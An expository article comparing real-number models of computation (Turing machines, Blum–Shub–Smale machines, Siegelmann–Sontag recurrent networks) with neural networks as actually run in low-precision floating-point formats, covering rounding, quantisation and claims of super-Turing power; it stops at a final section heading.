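# Real-number models of computation and what neural networks can compute

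## How a network on paper differs from the network on a chip

Real-number models of computation are mathematical descriptions of machines that calculate with real numbers, including irrational numbers such as √2 and π. Digital computers work with finite strings of symbols instead. Theorists use real-number models to prove what neural networks can and cannot compute. Some results describe networks that can compute things that no digital computer can, and others describe tasks that no digital computer can learn. In practice, neural networks run on chips that typically store each number in 4 to 32 bits, and only some of the theorems carry over to those chips.

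### Weights, sums and training

A neural network is a function that turns one list of numbers into another, layer by layer. Each unit in a layer multiplies every incoming number by a weight, adds up the products together with one extra constant (the bias), and passes the total through a simple nonlinear function, the activation. The usual choice is ReLU, $\max(x,0)$, which leaves positive totals alone and turns negative ones into zero. In the notation that Boche, Fojtik and colleagues (2024) use in *Computability of Classification and Deep Learning*, a network with $L$ layers is

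$$T_L\circ\sigma\circ T_{L-1}\circ\cdots\circ\sigma\circ T_1,\qquad T_\ell(x)=A_\ell x+b_\ell,$$

where the matrix $A_\ell$ holds the weights of layer $\ell$, the vector $b_\ell$ holds its biases, and $\sigma$ is the activation. Transformers, the networks behind today's language models, add attention layers, in which each position of the input takes a weighted average over other positions. A function named softmax sets the weights of that average: it exponentiates a list of scores and divides each result by their sum.

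Training finds the weights. A program starts with random weights, runs the network on examples with known answers, measures the error with a loss function such as the average squared difference, and shifts every weight slightly in the direction that lowers the loss. It repeats this many times. Training runs on the same sort of chip as the finished network, so the weights are stored in a machine format throughout. Every weight is therefore a whole number divided by a power of two, and none can be exactly $1/\sqrt2$.

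The word "network" can refer to two things. The idealised network is a mathematical function with real-valued weights and exact arithmetic. The deployed network is that function as a machine computes it, with a particular number format, rounding rule, order of operations, software and hardware. Their outputs usually agree to several digits, but a theorem about the idealised network may not hold for the deployed one. For instance, even if small changes to an image provably cannot alter an idealised classifier's answer, they may alter the answer of the deployed version.

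### Which numbers a chip can hold

The integers are the whole numbers, and the rationals are the fractions of integers. A real number is computable if some program can print as many of its digits as anyone asks for. All rationals are computable, and so are √2, π and e. Turing (1936), in *On Computable Numbers, with an Application to the Entscheidungsproblem*, showed that one can list the computable numbers one after another, because each has a program and one can number the programs. No list can contain all the real numbers, so almost every real number is uncomputable.

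*Computing over the Reals* (Braverman and Cook, 2008) describes a real number whose digits no program can print. It is defined using a numbered list of all the polynomial equations with integer coefficients. The number's $n$th digit in base 4 is 1 if equation $n$ has a solution in whole numbers and 0 if it has none. The number exists, but a program that printed its digits would decide which equations have solutions, and mathematicians have proved that no program can do that.

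Chips hold none of these infinite sets. Fixed-point formats keep multiples of one fixed step. With a step of 1/16, for example, 0.1 becomes 0.125. Floating-point formats let the step grow with the size of the number. A floating-point number has a sign bit $c$, an exponent field $a$ of $e$ bits and a fraction field $b$ of $m$ bits (the "mantissa"). *ScaleSweep* (2026) gives the general rule for its value:

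$$(-1)^c\,2^{a-B}\left(1+\frac{b}{2^m}\right),\qquad B=2^{e-1}-1,$$

with a small change when $a=0$, so that the format can reach zero. The name of a format often states the two widths, so that E4M3 has 4 exponent bits and 3 fraction bits. The binary32 format, the long-standing default, has 8 and 23. Its shortened relative bfloat16 keeps the 8 exponent bits and cuts the fraction to 7, which preserves the range of binary32 at far lower accuracy. For 8-bit work, *FP8 Formats for Deep Learning* (2022) recommends E4M3 for weights and for the values that pass between layers, and E5M2 for the gradients that training uses to adjust the weights.

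| Format | Total bits | Largest finite value | First whole number it skips | What 0.1 becomes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| binary32 | 32 | about 3.4 × 10³⁸ | 16,777,217 | 0.1000000015 |
| bfloat16 | 16 | about 3.4 × 10³⁸ | 257 | 0.10009765625 |
| E5M2 | 8 | 57,344 | 9 | 0.09375 |
| E4M3 | 8 | 448 | 17 | 0.1015625 |
| E2M1 | 4 | 6 | 5 | 0 |

The 4-bit format E2M1 can represent only the sizes 0, 0.5, 1, 1.5, 2, 3, 4 and 6. To make it usable, engineers give each small block of numbers a shared scale. *Pretraining Large Language Models with NVFP4* (2025) describes the two main schemes. In MXFP4, 32 neighbouring numbers share a scale that must be a power of two. NVFP4 uses blocks of 16, a finer scale stored in E4M3, and one further scale for the whole array. Nvidia's Blackwell chips support both schemes, according to *Search Your Block Floating Point Scales!* (2026), which also gives the standard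 scale as the largest value in the block divided by the largest value of the format.

If the largest weight in a block is 0.75, the scale is 0.75/6 = 0.125, and the available sizes are 0, 0.0625, 0.125, 0.1875, 0.25, 0.375, 0.5 and 0.75. A weight of 0.6 becomes 0.5, a weight of 0.3 becomes 0.25, and a weight of 0.03 becomes 0. Replacing a network's numbers with ones from such a small set is called quantisation. The rounded value of a weight also depends on the other weights in its block. If the largest had been 0.375, the weight of 0.03 would have become 0.03125.

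The name of a number format does not fully specify how it behaves. *Unit Scaling* (2023) lists two proposed 8-bit formats that both have 4 exponent bits and 3 mantissa bits, but the exponents run from −7 to 7 in one and from −6 to 8 in the other. *Golden Ruler* (2026), a catalogue of formats with test values, records that one implementation of E4M3, where the maximum is 448, converts 1000 to 448, while another converts it to NaN ("not a number", the marker for an invalid result). Any later sum that includes a NaN is also NaN. The published standard permits both conversions, so two machines can load identical weights, follow the same standard and still run different deployed networks.

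### Rounding, and why the order of a sum matters

After each operation, the chip has to round the exact result to a number that the format contains. Under the usual rule, given in *On the Expressive Power of Floating-Point Transformers* (Park, Park and Hwang, 2026), it chooses the nearest such number or, if two are equally near, the one whose last fraction bit is zero. This way of breaking ties is called "ties-to-even".

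Consider $2^{24}+1$, or 16,777,217, in binary32. The format keeps 24 significant bits, 23 of them in the fraction field and one implicit leading 1. Up to $2^{24}$ it therefore contains every whole number, and just above $2^{24}$ only every second one. The exact sum lies halfway between $2^{24}$ and $2^{24}+2$. The last fraction bit of $2^{24}$ is zero, so the tie goes to $2^{24}$, and the 1 is gone. Hence

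$$(2^{24}+1)-2^{24}=0,\qquad\text{but}\qquad (2^{24}-2^{24})+1=1.$$

Floating-point addition, unlike addition of real numbers, is not associative, so the grouping of the terms can change the result. This matters because a network's computation consists mostly of long sums. On paper, a ReLU unit with weights 1, 1 and −1 and inputs $2^{24}$, 1 and $2^{24}$ outputs 1. On a chip using 32-bit floating point, it outputs 0 or 1, depending on which terms the program adds first. Park and colleagues used this effect to prove that a floating-point transformer can respond to the order of its inputs in cases where the idealised transformer provably cannot.

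A sum can also stop growing. If a program repeatedly adds 1 to a total, the total stops at 16,777,216 in binary32 and at 256 in bfloat16. Totals of 256 are not unusual inside a network, so hardware often adds up low-precision products in a wider format. Rounding errors are usually far smaller than in these examples. For numbers in the normal range, one rounding changes a result by at most about 6 parts in 100 million in binary32 and about 4 parts in 1,000 in bfloat16. Errors of that size rarely matter to a user, but they matter to a theorem whenever its proof depends on a quantity smaller than the error.

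### Turing's machine and numbers by approximation

Turing wanted to define exactly what a person can calculate with pencil and paper by following fixed rules. His machine has a finite number of internal conditions and a tape divided into squares, each of which holds one symbol or none. At each step the machine scans one square. Its current condition and the scanned symbol determine what it writes or erases, whether it moves one square left or right, and which condition it enters next. Time and tape are unlimited. The Turing machine is the standard model of digital computation, and no digital computer can compute anything that a Turing machine cannot.

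A machine of this sort never holds all of a real number like π, but prints its digits for as long as it runs. In 1936 Turing defined the computable numbers this way. He defined computable functions only for inputs that are themselves computable, because "there is no general method of describing a real number". Under the modern definition, which dates from the 1950s and which Braverman and Cook lay out, a function $f$ is computable over the reals if a program can approximate $f(x)$ to any requested accuracy. Given a request for an error below $2^{-n}$, the program works out how accurately it needs $x$, say to within $2^{-m}$, and receives a fraction that close to $x$. It then has to return a fraction within $2^{-n}$ of $f(x)$, whichever approximation of $x$ it received.

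No deployed network works like this. The definition lets the program request more digits whenever it needs them, whereas a chip running in bfloat16 has only 8 significant bits for each number.

### The Blum–Shub–Smale machine

In *On a Theory of Computation and Complexity over the Real Numbers* (1989), Blum, Shub and Smale (BSS) proposed a machine that stores real numbers exactly. They had numerical analysis in mind, where someone analysing Newton's method for solving equations treats $x - f(x)/f'(x)$ as a few arithmetic operations on a number $x$ and does not count bits. A BSS machine is a flow chart. Its computation nodes apply polynomials, or ratios of polynomials, to the stored numbers in one step and without error. Its branch nodes test whether a polynomial of those numbers is negative and choose the next node based on the result. Another type of node fetches numbers from far along the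 memory, so that one machine can handle inputs of any length. Braverman's *On the Complexity of Real Functions* (2005) contrasts this approach, which changes the machine, with the approximation approach, which applies the ordinary machine to real numbers.

The program of a BSS machine may contain any real number as a constant, which lets the machine decide sets that no Turing machine can. To show this, Blum and colleagues take any set $S$ of positive whole numbers and let $s$ be the number whose $n$th binary digit is 1 if $n$ is in $S$ and 0 if it is not. A machine with $s$ built in can decide whether $n$ is in $S$ by shifting the digits along and reading the $n$th, in roughly $n\log n$ steps. It only has to look up the answer, because the constant already contains all of them. Networks with arbitrary real weights can store answers in the same way, and this is the basis for the claim that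 they are stronger than Turing machines.

Boche, Fono and Kutyniok (2022), in *Inverse Problems are Solvable on Real Number Signal Processing Hardware*, prove that a BSS machine can evaluate an idealised network exactly if it can evaluate the activation function. The machine computes weighted sums by addition and multiplication, and ReLU with a single branch. They also say that no such machine exists and that it is unclear whether anyone can build one.

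### Neither model contains the other

A machine that works with approximations can compute two ordinary functions that a machine with exact real numbers cannot.

A BSS machine can test whether $x \ge 0$ with one branch node. A program that works from approximations of $x$ cannot do this test correctly for every $x$. Suppose it answers "yes" for $x=0$ after reading $x$ to within some finite accuracy $2^{-m}$. The same approximation is also valid for some slightly negative numbers, so the program wrongly answers "yes" for them too. Reading $x$ more accurately only brings these numbers closer to zero. The same argument works for any function with a jump, and Braverman and Cook state the general theorem that a function computable over the reals must be continuous.

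Turing had encountered this by 1937, when he published a correction to his paper. For any machine, we can define a number that equals exactly 1/2 if the machine never prints a 0, and $1/2-2^{-m-3}$ if it prints its first 0 at step $m$. Anyone can approximate this number as closely as they like by watching the machine run for long enough. Its first binary digit is 1 if the machine never prints a 0, and 0 otherwise. A general method for finding that digit could therefore be used to determine whether any given machine ever prints a 0, and Turing had already proved that no method can do this.

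This failure occurs only at $x=0$. Boche and Pohl (2022), in *On non-detectability of non-computability and the degree of non-computability*, point out that one Turing machine can confirm $x>0$ whenever it is true and another can confirm $x<0$. Running the two side by side settles every case except $x=0$, where neither halts. Braverman and Cook concede that the step function "does not look hard". It is computable under a looser definition they mention, which requires only that a program can plot the function's graph to any accuracy.

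The exponential function $e^x$ is the reverse case, because a BSS machine cannot compute it exactly but it is easy to approximate. After finitely many steps, a BSS machine's stored values are ratios of polynomials in the input, and no such ratio equals $e^x$ on any interval. A similar argument rules out the square root. To approximate $e^x$ for $x$ between −1 and 1, Braverman and Cook add the terms $x^k/k!$ from $k=0$ to $n$. When $n\ge 4$, omitting the rest of the series adds an error of less than $2^{-(n+1)}$. Knowing $x$ only to within $2^{-(n+4)}$ adds less than $2^{-(n+2)}$, and so does rounding during the sum, so the total error stays below $2^{-n}$. For an error below one in a thousand ($n=10$), eleven terms and $x$ to about 14 binary places are enough. Computing $e^{e^x-1}$, which applies one exponential to the result of another, raises the required accuracy of $x$ from $n+4$ places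 to $n+8$, so a longer chain of operations can need a more accurate input.

Theorists have proposed ways to fix the BSS machine by letting it approximate its outputs, but Braverman and Cook warn that a good general definition of this kind is not straightforward.

Neural networks use both the step function and the exponential. ReLU can be computed in either model. It is continuous, and if $q$ is close to $x$ then $\max(q,0)$ is at least as close to $\max(x,0)$, so a program can approximate it without determining the sign of $x$. An idealised ReLU network with computable weights is therefore computable over the reals. Turning its final score into a yes or no requires a step function, which a BSS machine can evaluate but an approximating program cannot. Softmax contains the exponential, so an exact BSS machine cannot compute an idealised transformer.

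The chip can compare two stored numbers in one instruction and compute an exponential correct to a few digits, but the numbers it compares are rounded. For example, the sum $2^{24}+1-2^{24}$ is exactly 1, but a chip that adds from left to right in binary32 gets 0, so a test of whether the sum is above zero gives the wrong result.

### Four questions for a theorem about networks

The deployed network matches neither model, so it helps to find out which features of the model a proof uses. A reader can find most of them by asking four questions.

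1. *Which numbers may the weights and inputs be?* They may be all the reals, the computable reals, the rationals, or the contents of one format. A proof that needs a weight like the constant $s$ above, with infinitely many meaningful digits, concerns networks that no training run can produce.

2. *Are the operations exact?* If they are, the conclusion may depend on something as fragile as the 1 next to $2^{24}$. Impossibility claims need the same question, because "cannot compute exactly" is often a weak statement. Boche and Pohl's example is a circuit with one resistor and one capacitor. With rational component values, its voltage as it discharges from 1 volt is an irrational number at every rational time after the start, so no Turing machine can output it exactly. A Turing machine can still approximate it to any accuracy, and no engineer wants more.

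3. *How many bits does each number need as the input gets longer?* Keeping a count of $n$ items takes about $\log_2 n$ bits, and a binary32 total handles that up to 16.7 million items. Reading the $n$th digit of $s$ takes about $n$ bits, and a single binary32 weight runs out after roughly two dozen. Both are finite requirements for any particular input, and only the count would work at the lengths people use.

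4. *Must one fixed network serve inputs of every length?* Blum and colleagues took trouble to make this possible for their machines. Many theorems about networks ask for less and allow a new network for each length. That freedom can bring back what a ban on infinite weights took away: let the $n$th network carry just the first $n$ digits of $s$, and every weight is a plain fraction, yet the sequence as a whole still decides a set that no Turing machine can. Somebody would have to supply those digits, and no program can generate them for every $n$. A deployed network is a single member of any such sequence, with its weights already fixed and a longest input that it accepts.

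## Testing the claim that real weights exceed a Turing machine

Hava Siegelmann and Eduardo Sontag proved at Rutgers University in the early 1990s that networks of fixed size with real weights and exact arithmetic are stronger than Turing machines. The theorem's implications for a deployed network depend almost entirely on which numbers its weights can be.

### Integer, rational and real weights

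The networks in the theorem are recurrent. In a layered network the signals pass through once, from input to output. A recurrent network has loops, so its units keep updating one another for as many steps as the computation takes. If $x_i(t)$ is the output of unit $i$ at step $t$ and the $u_j(t)$ are the input signals, the rule is

$$x_i(t+1)=\sigma\Big(\sum_{j=1}^{N}a_{ij}x_j(t)+\sum_{j=1}^{M}b_{ij}u_j(t)+c_i\Big).$$

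The activation $\sigma$ is the saturated-linear function, which leaves numbers between 0 and 1 unchanged, turns negative numbers into 0 and turns numbers above 1 into 1. It is the difference of two ReLUs, $\sigma(x)=\max(x,0)-\max(x-1,0)$.

The number of units and all the weights stay the same for inputs of every length. The input is a string of 0s and 1s that arrives one bit per step, and the network eventually outputs one bit, its yes or no. Real numbers occur only inside the network, so one can fairly compare it with a Turing machine that gets the same strings. Computer scientists call a set of strings a language, and a machine decides a language if it answers yes to exactly the strings in it. Siegelmann (1993), in *Foundations of Recurrent Neural Networks*, sorts the languages that these networks can decide by the type of weight:

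| Weights | With unlimited time | In polynomial time |
|---|---|---|
| Integers | What a finite automaton can decide | The same |
| Rationals | What a Turing machine can decide | P |
| Reals | Every language | P/poly |

An algorithm runs in polynomial time if its number of steps grows no faster than some fixed power of the input's length. P is the class of problems that a Turing machine can solve in polynomial time. P/poly is the larger class of problems that the machine can solve in polynomial time if it also receives a short advice string, which may depend on the input's length but not on the input itself.

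A network with integer weights is a finite automaton, a machine with a fixed, finite number of states. All units start at 0, every sum is a whole number, and $\sigma$ turns any whole number into 0 or 1, so a network of $N$ units has at most $2^N$ states. It can check whether a string has an even number of 1s, but it cannot check whether a string has as many 0s as 1s, because that requires tracking the difference between the two counts, which can be arbitrarily large.

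### A stack inside one number

Rational weights remove this limit because one unit can then hold an arbitrarily long string. Siegelmann starts from the fact that a Turing machine's tape is equivalent to two stacks, one for the symbols to the left of the head and one for those to the right. Moving the head by one square pops a symbol off one stack and pushes a symbol onto the other. The network stores a stack with the bits $b_1,b_2,\dots,b_k$, counted from the top, as the number

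$$q=\sum_{i=1}^{k}\frac{2b_i+1}{4^i}.$$

In base 4, this number has the digit 1 for every 0 on the stack and the digit 3 for every 1. The stack 1, 0, 1 becomes $3/4+1/16+3/64=55/64$. Each stack operation is then a weighted sum, in some cases followed by $\sigma$:

| Operation | Formula | Result for $q=55/64$ |
|---|---|---|
| Read the top | $\sigma(4q-2)$ | 1 |
| Test for a non-empty stack | $\sigma(4q)$ | 1 |
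| Pop | $4q-2\cdot\text{top}-1$ | 7/16, the code for 0, 1 |
| Push 0 | $q/4+1/4$ | 119/256, the code for 0, 1, 0, 1 |
| Push 1 | $q/4+3/4$ | 247/256, the code for 1, 1, 0, 1 |

The code uses only the digits 1 and 3 because this leaves gaps between the possible stack values. A stack with a 1 on top has a value of at least 3/4, and a stack with a 0 on top has a value from 1/4 up to, but not including, 1/2. The function $\sigma(4q-2)$ rises from 0 to 1 between $q=1/2$ and $q=3/4$, where there are no stack values, so it always returns exactly 0 or 1. Ordinary binary has no such gap, because numbers beginning 0.0111… and 0.1000… can be arbitrarily close together. Telling them apart requires a step function, which no continuous activation can provide.

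The network also chooses an operation at each step by computing all four candidates for the new stack (unchanged, popped, with a 0 pushed, with a 1 pushed) and switching three of them off. A bit $\beta$ can switch a value $q$ on or off because $\sigma(q+\beta-1)$ equals $q$ when $\beta=1$ and 0 when $\beta=0$. A similar sum computes the logical AND of several bits, which is all the network needs to look up the next state of the control unit. This construction settled a dispute over whether universality required units that multiply their inputs together, as many researchers had believed.

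For a machine with $s$ control states and $p$ stacks, the construction takes $3^p s+s+14p+2$ units. A universal machine, which can run any program written on its tape, needs two stacks and 84 states. That makes 870 units, plus 16 for input and output, or 886 in total. Siegelmann and Sontag (1992), in *On the Computational Power of Neural Nets*, had put the figure at about 1,000, and Siegelmann calls even 886 very conservative. Kilian and Siegelmann (1996), in *The Dynamic Universality of Sigmoidal Neural Networks*, found a universal network that uses the smooth sigmoid $1/(1+e^{-x})$ instead of the saturated-linear function, again assuming no noise.

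### What the stack costs on a chip

The weights in this construction are simple fractions such as 1/4 and 3/4, which a chip can store exactly. The values of the stack units are harder to store exactly, because each symbol takes up two bits. Binary32 has 24 significant bits and holds 12 symbols. Binary64, the 64-bit format common in scientific computing, has 53 and reliably holds 26. Bfloat16 holds 4.

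The next symbol breaks the stack without warning. In binary32, a stack of twelve 1s has the value $1-2^{-24}$, the largest number below 1 in that format. Pushing another 1 should give $1-2^{-26}$, which rounds to exactly 1. Popping then gives $4-2-1=1$. The value stays at 1 however many symbols the network pops, so the stack never empties, and a program that should stop at the bottom of the stack runs forever.

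Higher precision raises the limit but does not remove it. The 886 units at 32 bits each hold 28,352 bits of state in total, so the deployed network has at most $2^{28352}$ states and is a finite automaton, like the network with integer weights. A laptop is also a finite automaton, strictly speaking, but it can get more memory without any change to its program, whereas this network's memory is the precision of a few numbers, which the number format fixes.

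Siegelmann's simulation implies that no program can decide, for every idealised network with rational weights, whether a given unit ever takes the value 0 or whether the network ever settles into a fixed state. The deployed network has only $2^{28352}$ possible states, so in principle one can decide both questions by running it until a state repeats, though this may be hopeless in practice.

### One weight that holds all the answers

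A Turing machine can simulate a network with rational weights step by step using exact fractions, so the stacks and loops don't let the network compute anything a Turing machine can't. Computing more than a Turing machine requires a weight with infinitely many meaningful digits, like the constant $s$ that a BSS machine can have built in.

In *Analog Computation via Neural Networks*, Siegelmann and Sontag encode Boolean circuits in this weight. A Boolean circuit is a fixed arrangement of AND, OR and NOT gates that handles inputs of one length. A circuit family has one circuit for each input length, and the circuits need not follow a common rule. Every language is decided by some circuit family, including languages no Turing machine can decide. P/poly is the class of languages decided by circuit families whose size grows at most polynomially with input length.

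Siegelmann and Sontag write each circuit in the digits 0, 2, 4 and 6. In their example, an AND gate connected to all three inputs is 042444. The 0 marks the start of the gate, 42 stands for AND, and each of the last three 4s marks a wire from one input, where a 2 would mean no wire. An 8 separates one circuit from the next. The digits for the whole infinite family form the base-9 expansion of a single number $\hat C$ between 0 and 1, which is one of the network's weights.

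To move to the next digit, the network multiplies by 9 and drops the whole-number part. Dropping the whole-number part is a discontinuous operation, but the sum

$$\sum_{j=0}^{8}(-1)^j\,\sigma(9q-j)$$

does the same thing for every number whose base-9 digits are all even. Suppose the leading digit is 4, so that $9q$ lies between 4 and 5. The terms for $j=0$ to 3 all equal 1 and cancel in pairs, the term for $j=4$ is $9q-4$, and the rest are 0. What remains is the original number without its first digit.

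For an input of length $n$, a subnetwork of 16 units shifts through $\hat C$, counts the 8s until it reaches the $n$th circuit and copies that circuit out. A network with rational weights then runs the circuit on the input. If the circuits have $S(n)$ gates, this takes on the order of $n\,S(n)^2$ steps, which is polynomial whenever $S(n)$ is. Only $\hat C$ has to be irrational. All the other weights are rational and do not depend on the language.

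Balcázar, Gavaldà and Siegelmann (1997), in *Computational Power of Neural Networks*, mention a language that a network with real weights can decide but a Turing machine cannot. If all Turing machines are numbered, the language contains the string of $n$ ones exactly when machine number $n$ eventually halts. No Turing machine can decide this language, because the halting problem reduces to it. One bit of advice per input length is enough to decide it, though, so a network with the right weight can do so in polynomial time.

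With exponential time, the network can decide every language, because the advice stored in the digits of $\hat C$ can be a table with the answer for each of the $2^n$ inputs of length $n$, and the network can look up the entry it needs. Siegelmann and Sontag show that most languages require exponential time on these networks. They also show that if the networks could find solutions in polynomial time whenever they can check them in polynomial time, much of the standard hierarchy of complexity classes would collapse, which most theorists consider very unlikely. Real weights are therefore not a plausible way to solve NP-hard problems quickly.

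Siegelmann and Sontag's example circuit has three inputs and four gates, and writing it out takes 26 base-9 digits. Each digit carries about 3.17 bits, so even this small circuit needs about 82 bits and does not fit in a binary64 weight, which holds 53.

### Why $T$ steps use only about $T$ bits

Siegelmann and Sontag also proved that if a network finishes within $T$ steps, truncating its weights and unit values to a number of bits proportional to $T$ does not change the answer.

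The proof follows the errors. Let $\epsilon_t$ be the largest error in any unit after $t$ steps. Each unit adds up $L=N+M+1$ terms (one per unit, one per input line, and a constant), and let $W$ be one more than the largest weight in absolute value. The function $\sigma$ never enlarges the difference between two numbers. If truncation changes each weight by at most $\delta_w$ and each unit value by at most $\delta_p$, then

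$$\epsilon_t\le LW\,\epsilon_{t-1}+L\,\delta_w+\delta_p,\qquad\text{so}\qquad \epsilon_t\le (LW)^t\,(L\,\delta_w+\delta_p).$$

The output only has to be right to within 1/4, because a final unit that computes $\sigma(2f-1/2)$ turns everything below 1/4 into 0 and everything above 3/4 into 1. In the worst case, keeping the error that small for $t$ steps takes roughly $t\log_2(LW)$ bits. In a network with 100 units, two input lines and weights up to 7, $LW$ is $103\times 8=824$, so the network needs nearly 10 bits per step, or about 10,000 bits for 1,000 steps. With binary32, the bound covers only the first step. A network whose weights are mostly small amplifies its errors far more slowly than this worst case.

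Hence, for any time limit, some network with rational weights gives the same answers as the one with real weights on every input processed within that limit, so no finite test can tell the two apart. Siegelmann and Sontag accept this and compare the weights to the stiffness and friction of a spring, which one could replace with rational numbers over any finite stretch of time. They say the difference lies in the long-term behaviour.

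A network without loops runs for a fixed number of steps, and *Bounds for the Computational Power and Learning Complexity of Analog Neural Nets* (Maass, 1997) proves a stronger result for such networks. If a network of fixed depth has piecewise-linear activations such as ReLU, any real weights, and an output rounded to yes or no, then some set of rational weights, with a number of bits polynomial in the size of the network, gives the same answer on every string of 0s and 1s. There are only finitely many such strings, so the conditions on the weights can be written, after a change of variables, as a finite system of linear inequalities. If such a system can be solved, it has a rational solution with a bounded number of bits.

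Maass also gives an explicit bound for networks in which every unit passes its output to only one other unit. If such a network has ten adjustable numbers and its activations change slope only at 0 and 1, fractions whose numerators and denominators have at most 108 bits are enough. The theorem guarantees only that suitable fractions exist, so rounding the original weights to 108 bits could still change an answer. It also treats each input length separately, so a sequence of such networks can still carry advice in its weights.

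### Sorting networks by the information in their weights

Weights can range from rational numbers to arbitrary reals, with varying amounts of information in their digits, and Balcázar and colleagues show that a network's power corresponds exactly to this amount. They measure it with a version of Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that prints a given object. Their version is based on how many bits are needed to recover the first $n$ bits of a weight and how long the recovery takes.

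| What is enough to recover the first $n$ bits of each weight | What the networks decide in polynomial time |
|---|---|
| A fixed amount of information, in polynomial time | P |
| About $\log n$ bits, in polynomial time | P/log, which allows advice of logarithmic length |
| Any program, however slow | The computable part of P/poly |
| Up to $n$ bits, so any real number qualifies | All of P/poly |

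Infinitely many further levels fit between P and P/poly, each strictly more powerful than the one below it. The proof relates weights to advice. A Turing machine can get the bits of a weight from its advice and use them to simulate the network, needing only about $T$ bits for $T$ steps. Conversely, a network can read its advice from a weight. The number of weights holding the information does not matter, because interleaving their digits combines them into one.

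A weight that no program can compute does not have to look random. Suppose the $n$th bit of a weight records whether the $n$th Turing machine halts. To recover the first million bits, we only need to know how many of the first million machines halt, a number that fits in 20 bits. We run these machines in parallel until that many have stopped, then mark the rest as never halting. We can't know in advance how long this will take, and no program can compute the count for every number of machines.

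The third row of the table matters most for artificial networks. A network whose weights can be calculated by some program cannot decide anything that a Turing machine cannot. It may still answer faster than a Turing machine that starts from nothing, because its weights can contain the results of a very long earlier calculation, much as a printed table of logarithms does. This advantage is called precomputation. Balcázar and colleagues remark that in many situations these computable weights are the only ones anyone can hope to implement.

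### The BSS machine on yes-or-no questions

A BSS machine with a constant like $s$ in its program can decide any language over strings of 0s and 1s, just as the network can. The BSS machine may be faster because it compares numbers exactly and its registers can hold numbers of any size.

The BSS machine counts each multiplication as one step, so by squaring repeatedly from 2 it can produce $2^{2^{40}}$, a number with more than a trillion binary digits, in forty steps. In Siegelmann and Sontag's networks, values stay between 0 and 1, and only about $T$ bits matter after $T$ steps. In the 1990s Pascal Koiran defined a weak version of the BSS machine that counts extra steps for operations that build up such large numbers. On binary inputs, the weak machine decides exactly P/poly in polynomial time, as do the networks with real weights.

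For the full machine, the question comes down to a problem called PosSLP. A straight-line program is a list of instructions, each of which adds, subtracts or multiplies two earlier results, starting from 0 and 1. PosSLP is the problem of deciding whether the final integer is positive. *PosSLP and Sum of Squares* (2024) credits Allender, Bürgisser, Kjeldgaard-Pedersen and Miltersen with using this problem to connect the BSS model to ordinary complexity classes. The connection is direct when the machine's only constants are 0 and 1. Whenever the machine branches, it tests the sign of a number it has built with a short list of arithmetic operations, so a Turing machine that could get answers to PosSLP in one step could follow it branch by branch. Conversely, a BSS machine solves PosSLP by running the program and checking the sign of the result.

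An ordinary computer cannot simply do the same, because the numbers may be far too long to write down, and approximating them fails when two huge numbers nearly cancel. In binary32 floating-point arithmetic, for example, $2^{24}+1-2^{24}$ evaluated from left to right gives 0 instead of 1. Computing the result of a long calculation to a guaranteed number of correct significant digits is closely linked to PosSLP.

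Allender and colleagues placed PosSLP in the counting hierarchy. The first level of this hierarchy above P is PP, the class of problems that amount to deciding whether more than half of an exponentially large set of cases pass a quick check. Programs at higher levels may consult solvers for the levels below. In autumn 2026, Meiburg (2026), in *∃ℝ ⊆ CH*, improved the bound with a proof, written almost entirely by ChatGPT, that a randomised polynomial-time program can solve PosSLP if it may consult a solver for PP. That puts the problem at the second level of the hierarchy. The program computes the remainders of the huge integer for many short divisors at once and reconstructs the sign from them.

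In *Convexity is overrated*, Pak (2026) applies the new bound to the problem of finding the length of the shortest path between two points on the surface of a four-dimensional solid. PosSLP still has no known polynomial-time algorithm, and nobody has proved that none exists.

Two proofs from the same weeks settled a related question about a BSS machine that may also guess real numbers and then check them. On yes-or-no inputs, and without built-in constants, such a machine can solve the existential theory of the reals, the problem of whether a system of polynomial equations and inequalities has a solution in real numbers. *Intractability of Hilbert's Nullstellensatz implies algebraic hardness of permanent* (2026) had listed as open whether this problem lies in the counting hierarchy. Meiburg's paper and a separate proof that OpenAI released on 6 October 2026 both show that it does.

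A Turing machine with a polynomial amount of memory can decide every problem in these classes. So a BSS machine with no information in its constants cannot decide any problem on binary inputs that a Turing machine cannot. At most it is faster, because the model counts an operation on a trillion-digit number as one step, and no chip can do that operation in one step.

### A network that takes the function as an input

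The results so far concern strings. *A Universal Uniform Approximation Theorem for Neural Networks* (Bournez, Cohen and Wurm, 2025) extends the match between recurrent networks and Turing machines to functions of real numbers. It constructs one fixed ReLU network that is applied repeatedly to its own output. The network takes a point $x$ (a list of $d$ numbers between 0 and 1), a number $\langle f\rangle$ that encodes a continuous function $f$, and an accuracy $\epsilon=2^{-p}$. There is a number of rounds $T$ after which the output is within $\epsilon$ of $f(x)$ for every $x$.

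The code $\langle f\rangle$ strings together descriptions of simpler functions $f_0,f_1,f_2,\dots$ made of flat pieces, where $f_i$ differs from $f$ by at most $2^{-i}$. The real number with this string as its binary digits is computable exactly when $f$ is computable over the reals. The number of rounds $T$ is polynomial in $p$ and in the time a Turing machine needs to produce a suitable approximation.

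The hard part was handling every real $x$. The older simulations work for inputs in a special code with gaps, like the stack code, but an arbitrary $x$ can fall on the boundary between two digits, where a continuous network cannot read the digit reliably.

Bournez and colleagues point out that the network will also approximate an uncomputable function if someone supplies the code for it. Checking only the network's weights will reveal nothing suspicious, because the information comes in through the input.

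### Find the constant and ask who supplied it

When a theorem shows that a network is more powerful than a Turing machine, the construction contains either a number with infinitely many meaningful digits or an infinite list of numbers that no program can generate. Testing the claim means finding that number or list and asking who or what could have supplied its digits.

The source of power beyond a Turing machine varies between models. It is the weight $\hat C$ in Siegelmann and Sontag's network, a constant in the program of the BSS machine, and part of the input in the network of Bournez and colleagues. It can also be in the starting values of the units, or in the choice of a new network for each input length. A search that covers only the weights of one network can therefore miss it.

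If the search finds nothing, the theorem may still be about speed, and the next thing to check is whether the model counts as one step an operation that takes a chip many steps, usually exact multiplication of enormous numbers. If the search finds the number but some program can calculate it, the network has no power beyond a Turing machine, though its speed may come from work done beforehand.

All the constants in a deployed network have finitely many digits. A language model with 8 billion weights in bfloat16, for example, holds 128 billion bits. If each bit were an entry in a table of yes-or-no answers, the table could cover every 36-bit question, which is less than five characters of plain text, but not every 37-bit question. Such a table is a finite digital program, so a Turing machine can run it. Anyone who claims that a physical network exceeds a Turing machine has to name a source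 of digits beyond those stored. The usual candidates are the training process and some continuous quantity in the hardware, such as a voltage.

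## Checking whether noise, training or analog hardware leaves the extra power intact

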